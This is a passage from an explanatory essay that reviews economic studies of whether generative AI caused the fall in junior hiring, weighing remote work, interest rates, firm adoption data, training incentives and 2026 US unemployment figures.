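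Even so, this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. The occupations with the most complementary use include registered nurses and maintenance workers, who mostly can't work from home. The estimates control for overall Claude use but not for remote work, education or interest rates. The same pattern could therefore appear if employers had stopped hiring trainees for desk jobs for reasons unrelated to AI but still needed people on site.

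The lack of a similar decline among older workers also suggests AI may be a cause, since anything that reduced demand for a whole occupation should have affected experienced staff too. However, a general hiring slowdown mainly affects people who don't yet have a job, and remote work could also hurt beginners most. Job advertisements, by contrast, fell at similar rates for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York researchers cited by Frank and colleagues.

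### Is November 2022 the right starting point?

Most of these studies compare the job market before and after ChatGPT's release. The release made people suddenly aware of generative AI, but the technology had been improving for years. Frank and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three months since 2024. GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, though it helped only programmers.

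Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, so any effect on hiring that depends on firms using AI should have been small in 2023 and grown later. A study that finds no sudden change in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, does not rule out this kind of gradual effect. Nor is a sudden change in that month strong evidence that AI was the cause, since so few firms were using it.

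The abrupt drop in young people's hiring that *You’re (not) Hired* reports came too soon to reflect much use of ChatGPT at work, but employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. Cappelli told Lichtenberg that companies paused junior hiring in 2022 and 2023 while they waited to see what AI could do. He also hears from employers that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. An experiment cited by Frank and colleagues casts some doubt on whether such expectations reduced hiring. When researchers showed employers evidence of AI's abilities, the employers raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans accordingly. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training. However, stated plans may be a poor guide to what firms do.

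Even the timing of the decline is disputed. Lambert and Schindler's chart shows the junior share of hires dipping in 2020 and 2021, and they date the sharp fall to late 2022. Deming uses the same chart to date it to early 2022, and points out that the share was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Whichever date is right, AI cannot have caused that five-point drop.

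Deming suggests that May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, would be a better starting point. But the ADP shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025, compared with 19% in June 2026. If AI began to matter only with agents, something else must have caused about four-fifths of the 2026 shortfall. The decline should also have sped up as agents spread, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures up to October 2026 show no clear acceleration. If AI caused most of the decline, most of its effect must have come from the much weaker chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

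### Remote work may have sped up AI adoption

Remote work may have led firms to adopt AI, so the two may not be separate causes of the hiring decline. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied US firms' job advertisements to see whether remote work made firms more likely to adopt generative AI. Technically advanced firms may be quicker to adopt both, so a simple comparison could mislead. Schubert therefore looked at firms that had been under pressure to offer remote work because other employers competing for the same workers were likely to offer it.

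He estimates that a firm whose share of remote jobs in its 2021 and 2022 advertisements was 10 percentage points higher had a 0.4-point higher share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Across occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points. These differences are small, but few advertisements mention generative AI at all, and the measure misses employees who use a chatbot but whose job descriptions don't mention it.

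Remote firms had already invested in cloud systems and hired technical staff, which made AI easier to introduce. Deming adds that remote work moved office conversations into shared documents, message threads and support tickets, which software can read. The effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly there, and suggests that these firms turned to automation to avoid the difficulty of managing scattered teams.

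If remote work encourages firms to adopt AI, and AI then reduces their need for juniors, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work is an effect of AI. Controlling for remote work would then understate AI's importance, while leaving it out would still overstate it. For example, a firm might stop hiring trainees in 2022 because they were hard to teach remotely, and never start again because an AI agent now does the work they used to learn on. Both causes would have contributed to the loss of those jobs, and no statistical control could separate how many were lost to each.

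## Do firms that adopt AI hire differently?

Suppose two accounting firms in the same city employ the same kinds of people, and therefore have the same exposure scores, but only one of them adopts AI. Higher interest rates or a weak market for graduates should affect both firms, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing accountants with electricians. If AI is causing the decline in junior hiring, the decline should be steeper at the firm that uses it.

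Studies comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't disagree. Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use have not cut early-career jobs faster than others. American firms that recruit staff to introduce AI employ fewer juniors than they otherwise might, while American firms that spend heavily on AI employ more. The studies define adoption differently. Firms also choose whether to adopt, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring.

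### Danish workplaces

The most detailed evidence comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard link survey answers to Danish government records of earnings, hours and occupations. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, legal professionals, journalists and teachers. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

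Workers reported that about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. Characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations. Many similar firms therefore made different choices, which makes the comparison between them more convincing.

Workers used chatbots much more where employers supported their use. Where employers offered no encouragement, company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily, and 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. About 17% of users with employer support had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% of users without it. Reviewing AI output and handling ethics or compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Most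 users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks.

These changes had no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out. The estimates for the two years after its release are close to zero and rule out an average effect above 2%. Earnings did not rise detectably even for daily users or people who reported saving over an hour a day.

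Chatbot users changed occupations more often. By December 2024, their hours in their newest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, roughly equivalent to four more in every hundred users moving into a new occupation full-time. The link was strongest in IT support and absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. However, people often change occupation for better pay, and chatbots may simply appeal to people who are new to a job.

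Early-career employment fell in several of the Danish occupations, including software development and legal work, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers made up about 8% of staff in late 2022, and their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an extra fall of more than about a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Since 43% did so, their encouragement could explain at most

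0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or just under a quarter of the decline.

That limit assumes that chatbots had no effect on hiring at the other workplaces, where many people also used them. The study compares workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less, so it would not detect a manager hiring one fewer trainee because the team uses ChatGPT without being encouraged to.

### American firms that recruit AI staff

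Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut back on juniors. They used LinkedIn CVs and job advertisements from Revelio Labs, covering about 281,000 firms up to March 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. To find these advertisements, they searched 199 million for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the integrator jobs. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of employment.

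From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The junior decline was concentrated in highly exposed occupations. It came from slower hiring, since fewer juniors left these firms than before.

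"Junior" here covers the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, which include about half the workforce at many firms. The Danish early-career group is much smaller, so both studies could be right about the people they cover.

The paper also reports that adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, a drop it puts at about 80%. That percentage is probably far too high, because it is based on an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter that appears to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger than the typical firm. The paper's other figures suggest that the average adopter hired about 15 juniors a quarter, which would make the drop about 27%.

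Some of the 4.0-hire difference may not be due to adoption, because adopters hired more juniors to begin with. If every firm had cut junior hiring by 20%, an adopter would have hired about three fewer juniors a quarter, while a non-adopter, which started at about four, would have hired 0.8 fewer. The calculation would then show adopters losing 2.2 more hires than non-adopters, even though both had cut by the same percentage. The 9% estimate avoids this problem because it compares proportional changes.

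Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that could affect junior hiring:

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |

Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to rule out other explanations for the 9% decline. It remained when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm and allowed for different trends in each industry. Between 2015 and 2021, junior employment at adopters had not responded unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates. This is only partial evidence against interest rates as the cause, because they rose much further and faster in 2022 and 2023. The researchers did not test whether remote work explained the decline, although Schubert found that it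 makes firms more likely to adopt AI.

Junior employment at adopters began falling in early 2023, when only about one in twenty of these firms had advertised for an integrator. The main analysis counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised in March 2025. Most of these firms may therefore have cut junior hiring before they made much use of AI.

A separate analysis uses the date of each firm's first job advertisement for an AI integrator. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. This is stronger evidence that AI caused the decline, because another cause would have had to affect different firms at different times, each soon after its first advertisement. But only firms that had advertised by March 2023 could be followed for two years, and they are a small minority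 of adopters.

### Firms that pay for AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payment records from Ramp, a business payments company, to Revelio's employment data for 21,559 American firms. The payment records show when each firm started buying AI and how much it spent. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar rate. The changes in the table are averages over the first two years after adoption, relative to the later adopters.

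| | Heavy spenders | Lighter spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average number of employees | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Change in headcount | +10% | No significant change |
| Change in entry-level headcount | +12% | No significant change |
| Change in entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

The growth at heavy spenders seems too large for AI to have caused all of it. After 18 months, their headcount was 32% above the level expected from the comparison. For an average-sized firm spending roughly $900 a month on AI, that is about eight extra employees. A start-up that has just raised money may well buy AI tools and hire staff at the same time. Of all adopters, 34% had venture capital backing, compared with under 10% of firms that never adopted.

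Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of this bias, but not all. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. Chance alone would produce such a difference in about one of every 20 months tested. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, and the third works for Revelio.

Firm size may explain some of the difference between these results and Hosseini and Lichtinger's. The firms that spent less on AI are closer in size to those that advertised for integrators, and the entry-level share of their staff also fell slightly. Small, fast-growing firms may hire juniors while larger firms hold back.

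Headcount also leaves out freelancers, whom firms can stop using without dismissing anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to study spending on online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. According to a summary by Kharazian and colleagues, firms that had relied heavily on these marketplaces cut that spending and adopted AI more intensively. Each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with about three cents more spent on AI.

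### Why adoption rates differ so widely

The share of adopters in these studies ranges from 4% to 43%, and the range is wider when surveys are included. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. In a Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models.

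Part of the difference comes from what the surveys count. Imagine 99 firms with 10 employees each and one with 1,000. The large firm and 15 of the small ones use AI, and 40% of the staff at those 16 firms use it themselves. The adoption rate could then be any of these:

- 16% of firms have adopted AI.
- 58% of workers are at a firm that has adopted it.
- 23% of workers use it.

Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but these differences cannot explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure only from 18% to 32%.

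Reported AI use also depends on how the question is worded and who answers it. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and an accountant who uses ChatGPT for emails might reasonably say no. When the Bureau asked instead about any business function, reported use in professional services rose by 10.6 percentage points, to about 33%. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey did not know whether their business used AI. Executives may know more but feel pressure to say that it does.

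Under the new wording, AI adoption has not risen much since then. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

Hosseini and Lichtinger classify a firm that never advertised for an AI integrator as a non-adopter, even if all its staff use chatbots. If chatbots also reduce junior hiring at such firms, comparing adopters with non-adopters will understate AI's effect.

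### What firms say about jobs

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms, presumably only among those using AI, used it to help with tasks, and that 2% reported cutting employment. Firms that had built AI into business functions or made operational investments in it were more likely to report declines in employment. After accounting for those factors, the researchers found no link between these declines and workers' own use of AI for their tasks.

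That distinction could help explain why the Danish and American studies conflict. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild a process around AI, and is less likely to remove work a junior would have done.

European evidence suggests that adoption has not reduced total employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. They predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, so that the European firm's own reasons for adopting would not distort the result. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4%, mainly at medium and large firms, with no adverse effect on employment. The result could still be distorted if demand was growing for a whole type of firm on both continents, because American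 adoption would partly reflect that growth. The study also excludes financial firms, and total employment can stay steady while firms replace junior staff with senior staff.

US job advertisements show a similar pattern. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no significant overall effect of AI adoption on job postings. If adopters advertised far fewer jobs in some occupations, they offset this by advertising more in others.

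Executives expect larger effects than they have seen so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are roughly consistent, because producing 0.8% more with workers who are 1.4% more productive takes about 0.6% fewer workers. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

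American executives were more pessimistic about jobs, expecting AI to reduce headcount by 1.2% over three years (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, while smaller companies expected to add more technical jobs.

Even a small cut in total employment could eliminate a large share of young workers' jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7% of jobs in the ADP payroll data. If the firms in that data cut total employment by 0.7% solely by hiring fewer people of that age, about a tenth of the group's jobs would disappear.

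### Three ways the comparison can mislead

Knowing exactly which firms use AI would not be enough to answer this question. The table shows three invented cases in which an adopter and a rival each start with 100 employees.

| What happens | Adopter | Rival | Apparent effect of AI | Jobs AI really added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter was already growing | 110 | 100 | +10 | 0 |
| The adopter wins clients from its rival | 105 | 95 | +10 | 0 |
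| Both cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work | 95 | 95 | 0 | −10 |

In the payment data, firms that spent heavily on AI had been growing by about 9% a year before they adopted it, compared with less than 2% for firms that never did. This creates a clear risk of mistaking their existing faster growth for an effect of AI. The risk is smaller in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard checked workplaces' earlier trends and found few differences between firms that encouraged chatbots and firms that did not.

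They also argue that Danish adopters cannot have taken much business from other firms. An adopter that won many clients would probably have needed more staff, but total hours at these workplaces changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. The 11 occupations also steadily accounted for 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. But that share covers workers of all ages, so it could hide a fall in junior jobs.

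The third case is the hardest to rule out. A firm that expects AI to do its trainees' work may stop recruiting them before it adopts any AI tools. If firms everywhere did this, the Danish comparison would show no effect, even though AI caused the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such hiring freezes could have caused the fall in early-career jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that American adopters cut back on hiring so soon after ChatGPT's release because they anticipated AI's effects, though the researchers cannot test this directly. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is usually cheaper than dismissing someone later, and mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled by mid-2023. If firms expected too much of AI, some of the lost junior jobs could come back.

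In the experiment described earlier, employers kept their hiring plans after learning what AI could automate, which gives this explanation little support. But *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) studied only German tax advisers and asked only about their short-run plans.

### What data from 2024 can show about agents

The Danish records end in December 2024 and Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in March 2025, before Claude Code's general release in May 2025, so both studies cover firms using chatbots and early AI systems. Much of the decline in junior hiring had already happened by then, and the studies can help explain that part, but they cannot show how firms will hire once agents do whole assignments.

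The Danish result is a particularly uncertain guide to the effects of AI agents. Workers with a chatbot still do the job, so their employer can leave the team as it is, but a firm that hands its bookkeeping to an agent has to decide who checks the results and whether it still needs a trainee. In the Census survey, falling employment was associated with this deeper kind of adoption. Brookings warns that even sound conclusions about one generation of models could quickly become obsolete.

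Kharazian and colleagues' data run to February 2026, so they include some firms that bought agents. But a firm that adopted AI in late 2025 appears in the data for only a few months afterwards, and heavy spenders' headcount had barely changed three months after adoption. The average 10% rise in heavy spenders' headcount includes later adopters, but only firms that had adopted by February 2024 could be followed for a full two years.

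## Why would AI affect junior staff most?

Novices gained most from AI in many of the experiments, yet in the jobs most exposed to AI, young workers are the ones whose employment has fallen. Both can be true if AI helps juniors with their work but can also do much of it without them. There is some evidence for this, but it is thin. A general hiring slowdown also hurts young people most and probably explains part of the decline.

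### Helping juniors or replacing them

Suppose a junior accountant costs $60,000 a year and prepares 300 tax returns, while a senior costs $100,000 and prepares 500. Each return costs $200 either way. If AI raises the junior's output by 30% and leaves the senior's unchanged, the junior's returns now cost $154 each. The firm may need fewer people overall, but it should want a larger share of them to be juniors.

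Suppose instead that juniors prepare the returns and seniors review them. If AI can prepare a return well enough to go straight to a senior, the firm will compare the junior's salary with the price of the software. How much AI would have helped the junior no longer matters. Experiments that compare novices with and without AI don't test this choice between the junior and the software.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more of the work that entry-level staff usually do. For a random half, this was standardised work, such as data maintenance or simple research. For the rest, it was work requiring judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring someone at 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point lower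 for the work requiring judgement.

This result supports the idea that AI replaces juniors because of the tasks they do. If firms needed fewer juniors only because each one had become more productive, the type of task should have mattered less. But the managers' decisions were hypothetical, and they were not asked whether they would also use AI instead of hiring an experienced person.

Most of these managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees and 25% expected to hire fewer experienced ones. Only 10% expected to increase their hiring of experienced staff, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would on average expect an increase.

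Firms may also keep their junior jobs but ask more of applicants. Rost and Stephany cite a study of software jobs that found that junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. For the remaining junior jobs, employers asked for more experience and stronger problem-solving and communication skills, so graduates without that experience are shut out of those jobs too.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

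New graduates' knowledge is mostly codified, and they gain tacit knowledge through practice. An accounting graduate knows the rule for depreciating a machine, while an experienced accountant may notice that a client's figures for the machine look wrong. Language models learn largely from text, so they should be better at applying the rule than at noticing the suspect figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable.

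To test this, the researchers built an index for each kind of knowledge. According to the paper's appendix, they gave the AI model GPT-5.4-mini descriptions of 7,514 job titles from ADP's payroll data and had it rate each job from 1 to 10 for its reliance on codified knowledge and, in a separate query, on tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical work as examples of tacit knowledge. The researchers then averaged the ratings within each occupation and classed the occupation as high or low on each index, so an occupation could be high on both.

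Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations that relied heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that relied heavily on tacit knowledge. Only the tacit-knowledge result remained statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers with degrees.

As with the overall ADP gap, controlling for education makes the first result hard to interpret. The codified index partly measures education. The model's instructions define codified knowledge as something taught through education, and the paper's main text describes an index based on the education a job requires.

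The tacit-knowledge result is more robust, but it may have little to do with AI. The examples also include construction, therapy and food production, where demand for experienced workers could have grown for other reasons. AI can learn tacit knowledge when there is a record of what worked, as the customer support assistant did from past chats. Experience may therefore protect senior staff less as firms record more of their work.

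### Automating and complementary use

Data on how people use AI provide a more direct test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude to estimate this equation for each age group:

*g* = *a* + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*U*.

Here *g* is the percentage change in an occupation's employment between November 2022 and June 2026. *A* is automating use, *C* is complementary use and *U* is overall use of Claude, all measured in standard deviations. The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference in *g* between occupations that differ by one standard deviation in automating use but have the same *C* and *U*. The table shows *b*₁ and *b*₂ in percentage points.

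| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Greater use of AI to automate work is linked to lower employment among the youngest workers. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment is about 2% higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. Both links are statistically significant and hold up with newer data on Claude use.

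The first column is what we would expect if AI were taking over junior tasks. However, every worker in an occupation gets the same score, so the regression doesn't show whether juniors or seniors used to do the automated work. The second column is weaker evidence of an age difference than it appears. For workers aged 22 to 25, the 95% confidence interval for complementary use runs from about −2.5 to +5.7, so this kind of use may help them as much as it helps people in their forties.

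### What a hiring freeze can explain

A hiring slowdown shrinks the young workforce faster than the older one, even if AI plays no part. Suppose a firm's yearly hires equal 40% of its young workforce and 10% of its older workforce, and departures normally match hires in each group. If the firm cuts hiring by 20% in both groups and departures don't change, the young workforce shrinks by 0.2 × 40% = 8% in a year and the older one by 0.2 × 10% = 2%.

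Ageing can make the difference larger. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that goes a year without hiring or layoffs. By the end of the year, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have joined, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on their view of AI.

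Firms may also become choosier when hiring slows. In a model by Forsythe (2022), firms hire every applicant when applicants are scarce, because leaving a vacancy open is costly. In a downturn each vacancy attracts more applicants, so firms can choose to hire only those with experience.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes most of young people's difficulties to the general slowdown. The share of recent US graduates in work fell by 3.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. In its model, fewer job openings lowered the share by 2.6 points and rising demand for AI skills lowered it by 0.8. Other factors partly offset these declines. But demand for AI skills is a poor measure of AI replacing juniors. If firms advertise fewer junior jobs because AI does the work, the model includes that drop in the general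 fall in openings.

An equal cut in hiring cannot explain the gap between more and less exposed young workers. If young analysts and young electricians have the same hiring rate, an equal cut shrinks both groups by 8%. In the ADP data, however, young people's employment fell in more exposed occupations and rose in the others. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, which could produce such a gap. But the larger slowdown in those occupations still needs an explanation, which could be AI, interest rates or something else.

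A deeper hiring cut in exposed occupations should also affect older workers. At the hiring rates above, the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers would imply a gap of about 4.5 points among older ones. For workers aged 41 to 49, the ADP data show a gap of 3 points in the opposite direction, and the confidence interval rules out a shortfall of 4.5 points, though the intervals for workers aged 35 to 40 and those over 50 do not. This is only weak evidence against the freeze explanation, because the expected gap would be smaller if firms normally hire fewer older workers than I assumed.

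Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations have fallen at similar rates, which fits the freeze explanation better. A study of 110 economies cited by Rost and Stephany also found no significantly larger decline in junior vacancies. However, a single advertisement for a graduate programme can lead to dozens of hires, and firms can give a job advertised as junior to someone with experience.

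### Who will train the next experts?

Firms that hire fewer juniors today will have fewer people to promote later. Large technology companies in South Korea used to recruit software engineers in groups, but the leading ones have stopped open recruitment of juniors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that only 4.4% of the country's IT job advertisements were for entry-level positions, though it cautions that AI's role is hard to establish.

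Firms have always had a reason to avoid training people, since a competitor can hire them afterwards. Junior work has helped solve this problem by paying for the training. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

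Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), model when training remains worthwhile. In their model, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid, can leave at any time, and produces *K* a year at first and *Y* once fully trained. To keep the trainee from leaving, the firm must teach fast enough for the trainee's output to grow at the interest rate *r*. Training then takes ln(*Y*/*K*)/*r* years. Growth and discounting cancel out, so each year of the trainee's work is worth *K* in today's money, and the firm's total gain is

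*K* × ln(*Y*/*K*) / *r*.

The firm's gain is largest when *Y*/*K* = *e*. If *Y* is $300,000 and *r* is 10%, the firm does best to start the trainee at an output *K* of about $110,000 and spread the training over ten years, for a gain of $1.1 million. If AI can do work worth up to $200,000 a year almost for free, the trainee is useful only above that level. Training then lasts about four years, and the gain falls to about $810,000, before subtracting the cost of teaching.

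AI could also make experts more productive. If it doubled *Y* to $600,000, the firm's gain would rise to about $2.2 million, twice what it was before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between AI's effect on the least a trainee can usefully do and its effect on the most. Firms would struggle to tell which effect was stronger, because both change as models improve.

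*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation could do harm even if every junior still finds a job. In the model, novices work alongside an expert and eventually become as skilled as that expert. The best experts each train several novices, so their methods spread. If automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, the other novices have to learn from weaker experts, and later pass on those experts' methods.

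In Ide's numerical example, automation cuts the number of novices each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. Output after *t* periods, relative to what it would have been without the change, is

1.68 × 0.84^*t*.

Output is 68% higher at first than it would have been without the automation, about the same after three periods and 16% lower after four. Each period is about ten years, judging by the discount rate. The economy still grows, but more slowly. These numbers are illustrative, and the effect can reverse if AI lets the best experts run more projects and take on more novices, or if it creates new work for novices. Ide's model predicts that graduates will move to less prestigious firms, but he has only anecdotes that this is happening.

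### Could AI make it easier to become an expert?

AI might also help people learn faster, as it did for new customer support agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people could build expertise by practising in AI simulations. This could open professions to people who can't get a first job, although they might have to pay for practice that juniors used to get in paid jobs. Danish chatbot users moved into new occupations more often than non-users. This is consistent with AI lowering barriers to entry, but doesn't prove that it does.

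But faster learning could make firms less willing to train juniors. A junior lawyer who becomes an expert sooner spends less time doing low-paid work that is profitable for the partners. Kellogg Insight mentions two possible remedies. Trainees could accept lower pay for a period after their training, or governments could subsidise the training. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certified training.

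Firms could also change what juniors do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that once AI does the codified work, juniors can become experts only by taking responsibility for the hardest work. The firm would have to accept lower-quality work while they learned, and a competitor could still hire them once they were good at it.

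## Have layoffs and unemployment risen among professionals?

There is little sign in the United States that more experienced professionals are losing their jobs and looking for work, as we would expect if AI were displacing them as well as keeping newcomers out. Graduate unemployment rose during 2025 but has since partly fallen back, and the job cuts that companies attribute to AI are tiny compared with normal turnover. Recent graduates have a high unemployment rate for people with degrees, but this began before ChatGPT. However, the surveys are too small to rule out a modest rise in unemployment caused by AI.

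### The national figures

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published the November 2025 rate as 4.6% in *The Employment Situation* (2025).

The fall in unemployment is weak evidence that jobs are easy to find. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the labour force shrank by about a million over the year. If that million people had stayed in the labour force and were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, the same as a year earlier. That is an extreme assumption, since people also retire or leave the country, and the Bureau updates the population estimates behind its survey every January. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

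Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was lower, at 2.6% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The table compares them with people who finished high school but did not go to college. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed.

| Unemployment rate, aged 25 and over | High school only | Bachelor's degree or higher | Gap, points |
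|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| November 2025 | 4.4% | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| September 2026 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| October 2026 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 1.2 |

In 2025 unemployment rose among graduates and stayed the same among high school leavers, as one would expect if AI were hurting office work in particular. The rise is unlikely to be chance, because it exceeded the Bureau of Labor Statistics' margin of error for changes in the graduate rate, which is about 0.35 points. Graduate unemployment reached 3.0% in early 2026, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026), and then fell while AI agents were spreading.

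The last two rows show why one month's figures are weak evidence of a change. Compared with 2024, the advantage of having a degree had shrunk by a tenth in September and by almost half in October. Most of the difference between the two months comes from a 0.6-point drop in the rate for high school leavers, which is about the size of that rate's margin of error.

Employment in the industries where most office professionals work has barely changed over the past year, according to the Bureau's figures up to November, reported in Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026).

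| Industry | Jobs, November 2026 | Change over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | 22.59 million | +197,000 (+0.9%) |
| Financial activities | 9.08 million | −103,000 (−1.1%) |
| Information | 2.74 million | −109,000 (−3.8%) |
| **Total** | **34.41 million** | **−15,000 (0.0%)** |

The information sector, which includes software publishing, film and broadcasting, has shrunk to its 2015 size. But it is a small sector, and some of its former workers now do similar work for employers the Bureau classifies under other industries. Professional and business services, which includes law, accounting and consulting firms, has been growing since October 2025. That sector also includes office cleaners and temporary staff, so its growth doesn't show that law firms are hiring more lawyers.

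### Recent graduates

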